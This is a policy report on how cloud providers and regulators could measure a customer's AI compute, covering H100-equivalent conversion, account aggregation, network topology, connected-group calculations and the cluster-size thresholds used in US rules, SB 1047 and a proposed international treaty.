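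### Converting to H100-equivalents

If a customer holds several types of chip, the provider can convert each type and add up the results:

H100-equivalents = sum over chip types of (number of chips × peak rate of that type ÷ peak rate of an H100)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares chips by their peak rate for 8-bit arithmetic, which is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for an H100. By this measure, Nvidia's newer GB200 GPU counts as 2.53 H100s, and Amazon's Trainium2 chip counts as about 0.66. A customer therefore holds about 10,400 H100-equivalents with 4,096 GB200s, but about 2,700 with the same number of Trainium2s.

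The peak rate depends on the number format, since most AI chips, including the H100, roughly double their speed when they use half as many bits per number. Advertised peaks may also assume sparsity. Nvidia's chips can skip half of the multiplications if half the numbers in a table are zeros in a fixed pattern, and some published figures count the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. Large training runs generally use full ("dense") tables, so they don't get this speed-up.

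The same 16,384 H100s can therefore have three different peaks:

| Arithmetic | Peak of 16,384 H100s |
|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| 8-bit, dense | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |

Oracle advertises the highest of these figures for a cluster of this size. A threshold in FLOP/s can be interpreted in ways that differ by a factor of four unless the regulator specifies the number format and rules out sparsity.

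Converting to H100-equivalents removes most of this problem if both peak rates use the same number format. Mixing formats can cause large errors. For example, Oracle announced a peak of 16 zettaFLOPS (1.6 × 10²² FLOP/s) for its 800,000-GPU clusters without naming a format. That is 20,000 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, about four times Epoch AI's dense 8-bit rate for a GB200, so it probably refers to 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity. Dividing Oracle's figure by the H100's dense 8-bit rate would give 8 million H100-equivalents. If the GPUs are about as fast as GB200s, using dense 8-bit rates for both chips gives 2 million.

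Even a correct conversion to H100-equivalents accounts only for arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak rate as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent, but its memory is larger and faster. Oracle reports that this makes language model inference up to 1.9 times as fast.

### Adding up a customer's accounts

Large companies often divide their cloud use among many accounts, such as one per team. To find a company's peak, a provider has to add up the chips held across all its accounts at each moment and take the highest total. Adding up each account's own peak can overstate the figure, because accounts may peak at different times. If one team holds 3,000 chips in the first week of a month and another holds 3,000 in the third, the company never holds more than 3,000 at once.

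AWS already adds up machines across accounts to apply its limit of 256 machines on any date to a customer's whole organisation. Shared reservations take more work to count. Google Cloud customers can share one reservation with up to 100 other projects. AWS's *Assign billing of your shared Amazon EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations* (2024) explains that when customers share a standard reservation, each account pays for the machines it uses and the owner normally pays for the rest. A single cluster can therefore appear on dozens of bills, none of them large. The provider can find the total in the reservation record, and AWS has a command that lists how many machines in a reservation each account is using.

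The provider also has to add up a customer's chips across regions, the separate areas in which it runs data centres. Chips in Virginia and Oregon both count towards the total, even if the links between them are too slow for the chips to train one model together.

All of this relies on the provider knowing which accounts belong to the same customer. A customer could try to hide its size by opening accounts in the names of several companies. The provider can compare owners, payment details, internet addresses and devices, but Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake many of these. Traffic between the machines is harder to hide. If two supposedly unrelated accounts constantly exchange large amounts of data, their machines may well be working on the same job.

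A provider cannot count chips that the customer rents elsewhere. In 2026 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI, so each of them could count only some of OpenAI's chips.

### Resellers, bare metal and whole buildings

A provider may rent 10,000 chips to a company that rents them out again. The provider would see one customer with a high, steady peak, but the actual users could be 500 small businesses or a single AI developer, and only the reseller can tell which. The provider could require the reseller by contract to report its largest customer's peak. Nanos and colleagues were tracking 209 GPU cloud providers in late 2025, so a chain of rentals could pass through companies with very different record-keeping standards.

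It can be unclear who holds a chip even when everyone is open about the arrangement. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Anthropic pays for the computing. Microsoft has a similar service for OpenAI's models, but OpenAI did not pay for those chips. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding such chips could change its figures for the two developers by 10% to 25%. It notes that a developer may not be able to move these chips to other work, such as research. For spotting training runs, it makes sense to assign each chip to whoever can decide what it runs.

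Cloud companies usually run their own software between the customer and the hardware, and can take readings from it. Bare-metal rental removes this software and gives the customer direct control of the machine. Oracle's *Accelerating AI Workloads with OCI Supercluster* advertises bare-metal machines because the software slows the work down. Without it, the provider can't easily read the chips' activity counters, but it still knows how many machines it has handed over, so it can measure the peak as usual. It can also monitor the machines' power use and network traffic from outside. Power use shows fairly clearly whether a machine is working or idle, but it is a poor guide to how much arithmetic the chips are doing because it does not rise in proportion to speed.

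Some customers hold every chip at a site, which makes the count easy. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s, and presumes that Anthropic was the only or main user. But the count at such a site barely changes from month to month, so a provider can't use it to tell when a training run starts.

Counting chips is much harder if the tenant leases only the building and its power supply and brings its own chips. The landlord has no billing log for the chips and may know only how many megawatts the tenant can draw. Epoch AI estimates that servers and related equipment use about 1,450 watts per H100 and 2,090 per GB200, so the landlord can roughly convert megawatts to chips. A building with 100 megawatts for computing equipment could run about 69,000 H100s, or about 48,000 GB200s with the computing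 performance of 121,000 H100s. To choose between those figures, the landlord would have to know which chips the tenant had installed.

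## How can a provider tell which chips are able to train one model together?

A provider can work out which chips are able to train one model together by using records of where a customer's chips sit in its network and how fast each part of the network is. The chip count alone is not enough, because 20,000 chips on one fast network and 1,000 chips in each of 20 cities give the same peak count.

### Layers of connection

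AI data centres connect chips in layers. The fastest links join chips into groups of limited size, and slower links connect the groups.

Engineers call the fastest layer the scale-up network. Nvidia's version, NVLink, joins eight GPUs in each H100 server and can join 72 in a rack of newer chips. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack now in full production, each GPU has 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) of NVLink bandwidth, according to Nvidia's specifications.

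Google's equivalent is the pod, which can have up to 9,216 TPU7x chips, according to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. Each chip has direct links only to its nearest neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, so data for a distant chip has to pass through others. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the next training chip, TPU 8t, which has pods of 9,600 chips and twice the bandwidth. Google designed a separate chip, TPU 8i, mainly for inference, and its pods have at most 1,152 chips.

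Huawei's CloudMatrix384 joins 384 of its Ascend chips across 48 servers. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within one, and the delay is less than a microsecond longer, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Huawei said in September 2026 that more than 1,000 supernodes with this generation of chip were in use (TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026)). The newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD can join up to 8,192 chips, according to a Huawei announcement (AAP's *Huawei's SuperPoD Portfolio Creates New Option for Global Computing*).

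The data-centre network connects these racks and pods, usually over Ethernet or InfiniBand, a networking standard common in supercomputers. Each Vera Rubin GPU can send 1.6 terabits per second (Tbit/s) to other racks, less than a seventh of its speed within the rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. For TPU7x chips, speed drops by a factor of about 48 between pods. But the data-centre network can connect far more chips than a single rack or pod. Google's newest network, Virgo, can link 134,000 TPU 8t chips, according to *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026). Google Cloud gives a maximum of 960,000 for Vera Rubin GPUs.

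Links between buildings and cities form the outermost layer. Virgo can extend across several data centres, and Google also spreads AI work across campuses over its long-distance network (Koley and Singh, 2026, *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks*). Gupta and Mugazambi report that Google's software can run one training job on more than a million TPUs. Google also sells long-distance connections for moving data between clouds, in increments of 3.2 Tbit/s. If all the chips in a TPU7x pod shared one increment, each would get about 0.35 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

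| Connection | Chips it can join | Speed per chip, each way |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, H100 server | 8 | 3,600 Gbit/s |
| NVLink, Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 12,000 Gbit/s |
| TPU7x pod | 9,216 | 4,800 Gbit/s |
| Data-centre network, Vera Rubin | Up to 960,000 | Up to 1,600 Gbit/s |
| Data-centre network, TPU 8t | 134,000 | Up to 400 Gbit/s |
| Data-centre network, TPU7x | Several pods | 100 Gbit/s |
| One 3.2 Tbit/s long-distance connection | 9,216 at each end | 0.35 Gbit/s |

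The table converts every speed to the same unit because vendors use several. They often give scale-up speeds in bytes per second, summed over both directions, but network speeds in bits per second for one direction. A byte is eight bits, so two correct figures for the same link can differ by a factor of 16. Specifications also change. An earlier Nvidia page, marked preliminary, gave the Rubin GPU 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth instead of 3 TB/s.

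### Allocation and topology records

Customers with large jobs ask for chips that are close together, so the provider already has records of which chips it placed together. Google Cloud customers, for example, rent part of a TPU pod as a "slice" and choose its dimensions. A slice of 8 × 16 × 16 has 2,048 chips. Google can therefore tell from the order how many chips the customer will have on the fastest layer.

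On AWS, a customer can request that machines be placed near one another by putting them in a placement group. On a shared InfiniBand network, an operator can assign each customer a partition. Machines in different partitions can't exchange data, even if they use the same switches. But the operator can merge two partitions by changing a setting, without moving any cables, so a provider should count two partitions as connected if the same customer controls both.

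These records show which machines can communicate, or which ones the customer wanted close together, but not how fast the connections are. To find that out, the provider needs a map of the network. AWS gives customers a simplified map to help them arrange their jobs efficiently. Its network is a tree, and AWS's *How Amazon EC2 topology works* describes a tool that lists the three or four "network nodes" between each running machine and the top of the tree. According to Nvidia's *AWS Topology Provider*, each of these nodes represents a group of similar switches. Data has less distance to travel between two machines that share a bottom node than between two that share only the top node. Where several machines in a rack share NVLink, the tool also identifies their NVLink group.

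A second AWS tool does the same for reservations, before any machine starts. It shows only the upper part of each path, but that can be enough to identify reservations that are poorly connected to each other. In AWS's example, two reservations share only a top node, and AWS warns that communication between them will be inefficient. A provider could use this information to tell a booking for one cluster of 20,000 chips from several smaller bookings that total 20,000.

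The map that AWS gives customers covers only machines within a single zone, a small part of a cloud region (AWS's *DescribeInstanceTopology*). AWS also scrambles the names of the network nodes differently for each account (AWS's *InstanceTopology*), so an outside auditor with records from two accounts could not match the nodes in one to those in the other. AWS must know the real layout to run the network, and could do the calculation for all of a customer's accounts at once.

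### Finding the largest connected group

To measure how many of a customer's chips could work together, the provider can treat the chips as points and draw a line between any two that can exchange data at or above a chosen speed, b. It then starts a connected group with one chip and keeps adding any chip that has a line to a chip already in the group. When there are no more to add, it starts a new group with one of the remaining chips, and repeats this until every chip belongs to a group.

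K(b) = number of chips in the largest group connected at speed b or faster

A provider can count all the chips under a switch together if the switch is fast enough, so it doesn't have to check each of the roughly 200 million pairs that 20,000 chips form. Indirect connections also count, so the method works for TPU pods, where each chip links directly to only a few others.

AWS's documentation illustrates its map with four machines. Machines 1 and 2 share a bottom node. Machine 3 has a different bottom node but shares a middle node with them, and machine 4 shares only the top node. Suppose each machine has eight GPUs, which can exchange data at 3,600 Gbit/s inside the machine, 400 through a bottom node, 200 through a middle node and 50 through the top. (AWS does not give speeds for its example, so these are invented.)

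| Speed cutoff | Machines joined | Largest connected group |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Gbit/s | None | 8 chips |
| 300 Gbit/s | 1 and 2 | 16 chips |
| 100 Gbit/s | 1, 2 and 3 | 24 chips |
| 25 Gbit/s | All four | 32 chips |

The customer holds 32 chips in every row. The provider can follow the group over time by recalculating K(b) whenever the customer's machines change. It can then use K(b) instead of the chip count to calculate the sustained peak.

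The cutoff can also change which of two customers looks larger. Suppose one customer has 100,000 Vera Rubin GPUs on one data-centre network, and another has ten full pods of TPU7x chips, or 92,160 chips. At a cutoff of 2,000 Gbit/s, the Nvidia customer's largest group is a rack of 72 GPUs, while the TPU customer's is a pod of 9,216 chips. At 1,000 Gbit/s, all 100,000 GPUs count as one group, while the TPU customer's largest group is still 9,216. The ten pods count as one group only when the cutoff falls to 100 Gbit/s. A regulator that set a high cutoff would mostly be measuring how each manufacturer builds its racks.

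It is better to base the cutoff on the link speed that a large training run needs. In the simplified version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B run, each chip received 12.7 gigabytes (GB) of gradient data per 6-second step. That requires about 17 Gbit/s per chip if the chips can exchange data throughout the step. The parts of the work that need much faster links, such as tensor parallelism, can stay inside a server or pod. A cutoff of 10 to 20 Gbit/s would therefore be better for finding a run like Meta's than a cutoff of several hundred Gbit/s.

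### Congested and shared networks

The speed between two chips depends on how much data other chips are sending. Many data-centre networks are oversubscribed, meaning the links higher up the tree can't carry all the data that the chips below them could send at once. In Meta's Llama cluster, for example, which is divided into pods of 3,072 chips, two chips in different pods could communicate at the full 400 Gbit/s if there was little other traffic. If every chip sent data to another pod at once, each would get a seventh of that, or about 57 Gbit/s.

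At a cutoff of 100 Gbit/s, a provider that used the quiet speed would correctly find one group of 16,384 chips, all of which Meta used to train a single model. If it used the congested speed, it would find groups of no more than 3,072. At a cutoff of 20 Gbit/s, either speed would give the correct result. Congestion matters less on a non-blocking network, which has enough capacity for all its chips to communicate at full speed at once. Google's Virgo and the internal network of Huawei's CloudMatrix384 are non-blocking.

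Counting connected chips can also overstate how many are able to train one model together. If two halls of 10,000 chips each had only one fast cable between them, attached to one chip at each end, the calculation would count all 20,000 as a single group. The provider can avoid this by checking the network's bisection bandwidth, the total capacity between two halves of the network. Siman-Tov and Singh give 47 petabits per second (47 million Gbit/s) for Virgo with 134,000 chips. Each chip can therefore send about 350 Gbit/s to the other half if that figure counts both directions, or 700 Gbit/s if it counts one. The lower number fits better with Google's statement that TPU 8t has up to four times the network bandwidth of the previous generation, which had 100 Gbit/s per chip.

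Dividing total bandwidth by the number of chips can also mislead in the other direction, by ruling out chips that could train one model together. Suppose Meta had split its 16,384 chips between two sites, with a full data-centre network at each and a single 3.2 Tbit/s connection between them. Each chip's share of the connection would be only 0.39 Gbit/s, far below any of the cutoffs above. But each site could first add up its own gradients and then send only the 810 GB total, which would take about 2 seconds. Even if the chips did nothing else during that time, each step would take 8 seconds instead of 6, so the run would take only a third longer.

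That estimate leaves out long-distance delay and assumes that no one else is using the connection. Still, it suggests that a provider should not rule out a joint training run just because each chip's share of a link is small. The provider should also compare the total capacity between sites with the amount of gradient data a large model would need to send.

Many networks serve more than one customer, and a fabric of 134,000 chips may include dozens of customers' machines. So when a provider looks for one customer's largest group, it has to leave out everyone else's chips. Other customers' traffic can also reduce the speed available. Koley and Singh write that Google manages short bursts of traffic on its long-distance network to share bandwidth fairly between tenants. To account for this traffic, the provider could use the minimum speed it guarantees each customer, if there is one, or the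 typical speed at busy times.

### Chips that could communicate and chips that do

K(b) is an upper limit on how many chips a customer is using to train one model together. The map looks the same whether a customer with 20,000 chips on one fast network is training one model on all of them or running 2,500 copies of a smaller model on eight chips each.

Traffic measurements can help to tell the two cases apart. A provider can repeat the grouping calculation, but link two machines only if they exchanged more than a certain amount of data over, say, a day. The largest group would then be about eight chips for the customer with 2,500 independent copies, and close to 20,000 for the customer training one model. This works even if each machine sends data to only a few others, as often happens when software passes gradients around in a ring.

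The pattern of traffic reveals more than its volume. Heim and colleagues expect frontier training to show regular patterns that match how a model is divided among chips, fairly constant chip activity, and little communication with the internet. AI training also produces bursts, each lasting milliseconds, in which many chips send data at once. Koley and Singh say that conventional monitoring, which takes readings every 30 seconds, usually misses these bursts, while Google's newer equipment takes readings more than a thousand times a second. The simplified Llama run would complete about five steps between the 30-second readings, so a provider with the older kind of monitoring could see which machines exchange data, and how much, but not the rhythm of the steps.

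Traffic measurements at the data-centre network's switches miss data that stays on NVLink or inside a TPU pod. This matters little for a 72-GPU rack, but a full TPU7x pod has the arithmetic speed of about 21,500 H100s, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A customer could train a very large model inside one pod without sending any gradients over the data-centre network. To detect this, the provider would have to measure traffic on the pod's own links or rely on the size of the customer's slice.

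Machines can also exchange a lot of data without training anything. Two unrelated jobs may use the same storage system, for example, and a provider that counted storage traffic would wrongly group their chips together. CloudMatrix384 makes this mistake easier to avoid because it has a separate network for storage and management, so a provider could measure only the network that carries data between AI chips in different supernodes. But inference also uses that network. Huawei's system can have one set of chips process a user's prompt and another generate the answer, and it sends stored results between them. A large inference service could therefore look like a connected group.

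A provider also has to measure every network a job might use. Google built its Virgo network for traffic between chips and has another, Jupiter, for storage and ordinary computing. Siman-Tov and Singh say Google also uses Jupiter to connect several sites for very large training runs. If Google measured only Virgo, one run across two sites could look like two runs.

### Chips that limit their own connections

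A manufacturer could also limit the size of a connected group in the hardware. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues proposed this in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a RAND working paper. Their "fixed set" is a group of chips that communicate with one another at high speed but have only a slow connection to anything outside the group. The buyer could use each set for inference or for training smaller models, but could not easily combine many sets into a supercomputer. The proposal was meant to let some buyers abroad have advanced chips without the licence that export controls would otherwise require.

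With chips like these, the largest fast group would be the size of the set, however the operator arranged its network. A provider would not need to map the connections to know that limit. The difficulty lies in choosing the size of the set and the speed of the outside connection, because each affects the other. Suppose every set is large enough to hold at least one full copy of the model. The speed each chip needs outside the set, to keep up with the calculation, is then roughly:

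R = 2G / (n × s)

G is the size of the model's gradient, n is the number of chips in a set and s is the time for one training step. With the simplified Llama figures (810 GB and 6 seconds), each chip needs 17 Gbit/s in sets of 128 chips but only about 1 Gbit/s in sets of 2,048. To make each step take ten times as long, the manufacturer would have to limit the outside connection to 1.7 Gbit/s per chip in the smaller sets and about 0.1 Gbit/s in the larger ones. Inference could continue under either limit if the model fits in one set, because a written answer is only a few kilobytes.

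Small sets would therefore be easier to enforce, but existing products differ greatly in size. A limit of 72 chips would match one of Nvidia's racks but would break up a TPU pod. Repairs are another problem, since a replacement chip has to join the set, and any procedure for adding it could also help someone build a larger set. The chips would need a secure way to verify one another's identity, such as cryptographic keys installed at the factory, but the buyer would have the chips in its own building and plenty of time to tamper with them.

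Some policy proposals include this idea. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* lists fixed sets and bandwidth limits among the ways to enforce export restrictions. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which catalogues 20 hardware mechanisms, warns that the engineering behind such proposals is still largely unexamined. Fixed sets would also not affect chips that providers already have.

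## Which rules have used cluster size as a trigger, and where did they draw the line?

Between October 2023 and December 2024, a US executive order, a proposed federal regulation and two bills each set a threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s for AI clusters, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100s. None of the four is in force today. A treaty that researchers proposed in 2025 has a far lower threshold of 16 H100s. Most of the frontier-AI bills of 2026 instead base their thresholds on the compute or money used to train a model.

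### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) created two reporting duties. Companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most capable general-purpose models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, security and safety test results. Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report its location and computing power.

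Each duty had its own threshold, which applied until Commerce replaced it. The threshold for models was 10²⁶ operations of training compute, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. A cluster was covered only if it met several conditions.

The order required a cluster to be reported only if its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter". It did not define a data centre, so it was unclear whether a campus of several buildings counted as one. If it did not, a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two neighbouring buildings might have had no cluster to report.

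The machines also had to be "transitively connected" by data-centre networking of over 100 Gbit/s, so indirect links counted, as they do in K(b). But the order did not specify whether the speed applied to each chip or each machine. Google's TPU7x chips each get exactly 100 Gbit/s between pods, so if the speed applied to each chip, separate pods would not count as connected, and no single pod reaches 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A machine with four of these chips gets 400 Gbit/s, so it would meet a per-machine threshold.

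The last condition was a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. Because this was a theoretical maximum, utilisation made no difference. The number format did, but the order did not specify one. About 101,000 H100s reach 10²⁰ in dense 16-bit arithmetic. Half as many are enough if the count uses sparsity or 8-bit arithmetic, and a quarter as many if it uses both. At the rate Oracle advertises for its newest clusters, 5,000 GPUs would be enough, though the words "for training AI" might rule out that figure because it probably assumes 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity.

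The duty to report clusters applied to hardware, regardless of who used it. A cloud company with 150,000 connected H100s had to report them even if it rented them to 500 small customers. A customer that rented 30,000 chips in each of four data centres would not have had a cluster of reportable size.

Another part of the order told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce set its own criteria, a training run counted only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster that met the definition above.

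BIS sent known developers a mandatory survey in January 2024 to collect the information the order required. President Trump revoked the order a year later, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

### The Commerce Department's proposal

In September 2024, BIS proposed in a Federal Register notice (2024) to follow the survey with regular reports. US companies and individuals would notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations or any new cluster above the size threshold, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

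The proposal kept the figure of 10²⁰ but specified "without sparsity" and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as is usual in the industry. That left a factor of two between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. BIS also dropped the requirement for a single data centre, so two buildings with a fast enough link could count as one cluster.

The minimum network speed rose from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, which made the definition easier to avoid. Large H100 clusters often have 400 Gbit/s per chip, but in the simplified version of Meta's Llama run, each chip needed only about 17 Gbit/s. Halving the speed of Meta's links to 200 Gbit/s would have added about a quarter of a second to a 6-second step. If the minimum applied to each chip, a company building a much larger cluster could have stayed outside the definition by accepting a similar delay.

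The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was proposed but never finalized, and the executive order behind it is no longer in force. BIS accepted comments on the proposal until 11 October 2024. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that reporting would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year.

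### Two bills with the same figure

California's SB 1047 also used thresholds of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and 100 Gbit/s, but did not require the cluster to be in a single data centre. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the operator of a large enough cluster would have needed written procedures for checking any customer using enough computing resources to train a "covered model", meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million.

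For such a customer, the operator would have had to:

- record its identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model
- repeat the check before each further use on that scale
- keep the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down the customer's training or models promptly

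Of the four American texts, this bill came closest to using a customer's peak capacity as a trigger, but it set no time limit for the training run. The number of chips needed depends on how long the run lasts, so each provider would have had to decide how many were "sufficient".

Smaller providers had no such duty. If the threshold refers to dense 16-bit performance, a provider with 60,000 connected H100s would have been exempt, although a customer renting all of them could reach 10²⁶ operations in seven weeks. The fines were also low for companies of this size, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a $10 million limit for related violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

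U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues used the same figure in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill defined a "covered data center" as a set of machines in one place with a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, "including those" with links of over 100 Gbit/s. That wording seems to make fast links optional, so a building full of poorly connected chips could have counted. The owner would have had to report only its name and the building's location. Cloud providers would also have had to check foreign customers, with no minimum size. The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it died without a vote.

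### A treaty with a limit of 16 chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a much stricter system in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². To enforce these limits, governments would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Each government would send an international body a register of the chips and their connections within 120 days, then update it at least every 90 days.

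The threshold is low, and the definition of a cluster is broad. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to work on the same jobs. A cluster can also exceed the limit through memory alone, at 1,280 GB. Two servers with eight H200s each are within the computing limit, at exactly 16 H100-equivalents, but their roughly 2,256 GB of memory puts them over the memory limit. The memory limit is meant to stop a developer from spreading a training run over many small sites.

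Scher and colleagues also avoid most of the confusion over number formats. They multiply a chip's dense operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. An H100 scores about 15,800 whether it is rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A regulator could use the same method for a limit of any size.

The 16-chip limit is based on how long training would take. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster at the American threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours at 40% utilisation. The limit also affects almost no individuals, because 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

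Enforcement would be difficult. The team expects data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and those with 10,000 are probably easy too. It is unsure about those with 1,000 and thinks clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. No government has adopted the treaty, and the team acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

| Text | Location | Network speed | Size | Main duty linked to size | Status |
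|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | One data centre | Over 100 Gbit/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Owners report clusters | Revoked |
| Commerce proposal (2024) | Not specified | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 10²⁰ FLOP/s, no sparsity | Owners report clusters, including planned ones | Never final |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Not specified | Over 100 Gbit/s | At least 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Operators check large customers | Vetoed |
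| Romney bill (2024) | One place | Apparently optional | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Owners report name and location | Died in Congress |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty (2025) | One place, or linked | Over 25 Gbit/s if apart | Over 16 H100-equivalents | Governments register and monitor clusters | Proposal only |

### Cluster size in 2026

The US BIS rule on remote access, which took effect in 2026, uses computing capacity. It covers the capacity a customer receives, so it is closer to peak concurrent capacity than the older cluster definitions were.

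Commerce had earlier drafted a rule on chip exports, which it sent for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew on 13 March without giving a reason, according to btw.media. Reuters had seen a document under which an export of at least 200,000 chips might have depended on the buyer's side investing in American data centres or on a government promising security. That figure referred to the number of chips exported, wherever the buyer put them, and it never became law.

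The main frontier-AI bills define the models they cover by training compute or cost rather than cluster size. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute. The draft Great American AI Act uses the same threshold and adds a minimum of $50 million in revenue for developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft takes the 10²⁶ figure from recent state laws on frontier AI. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI models covers those that cost at least $100 million to train. Anthropic has circulated a draft with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, according to a post by the investor David Sacks that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill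 Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

Some energy and environmental proposals do depend on a data centre's size, but they measure it in megawatts. A House bill would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Based on Epoch AI's figures for power use, 50 megawatts could run about 34,000 H100s, a third of the old cluster line, or about 24,000 GB200s, equivalent to 60,000 H100s. Cooling would take some of the power, so the real numbers would be lower.

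*A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, would have new data centres estimate their electricity use at least 180 days before they open. The estimate would give officials early notice of a large site, but it would not identify the customers who will use the chips.

### Do the cluster and training lines match?

The executive order and the Commerce proposal used 10²⁰ FLOP/s for clusters alongside 10²⁶ operations for models. A cluster at the first line reaches the second in:

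10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days

That assumes every chip runs at its theoretical peak. At 40% utilisation, the run takes 29 days. Smaller clusters take longer but can still finish in a reasonable time, as the table shows for H100s in dense 16-bit arithmetic.

| Cluster's peak | H100s | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation | Large enough to report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 101,000 | 29 days | Yes |
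| 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 51,000 | 58 days | No |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 32,000 | 90 days | No |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,000 | 289 days | No |

A developer could therefore train a reportable model on a cluster a tenth of the reportable size. That run would take 289 days, slightly longer than the 8.6 months that Epoch AI considers the longest worthwhile run for a frontier developer, but a slightly larger cluster would finish in time. The threshold would have to be about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or 11,000 H100s, to cover every cluster that can reach 10²⁶ operations within 8.6 months. To cover those that can do so within 90 days, it would have to be about a third of the order's figure.

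The developer would still have had to report the training run, and if it did so honestly, the gap between the two thresholds would have mattered little. But the owner of the chips is often a different company, so cluster reports could also have helped officials notice a developer that didn't report its run. Officials would not have had those reports for clusters between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

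The gap mattered more in the part of the order about foreign customers, because a run had to cross both thresholds to be covered. A foreign company could have rented a cluster of 90,000 H100s and reached 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days, and the interim criteria would not have covered the run because the cluster was too small. If either threshold had been enough by itself, the run's total compute would have brought it within the rules.

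### How a fixed line ages

The 10²⁰ line was close to the capacity of the largest known AI data centre when BIS published its proposal on 11 September 2024. That was xAI's Colossus 1, which had taken the record nine days earlier with about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's data. The record has since doubled every seven months, a rate of tenfold in just under two years.

| Date | Largest data centre | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the 10²⁰ line |
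|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 23 June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 | 3 |
| 23 December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 | 4.7 |
| 28 May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 7.5 |
| 1 July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 11 |

By 28 May 2026, 21 of the sites that Epoch AI tracks had more than 101,000 H100-equivalents. That number would have reached 33 by 1 December if planned expansions were on time. These figures count all the chips at a site, which may not be on one network, so fewer clusters may have met the legal definitions. The number could also be higher, because Epoch AI does not track every data centre and the 8-bit reading of the threshold would include smaller sites.

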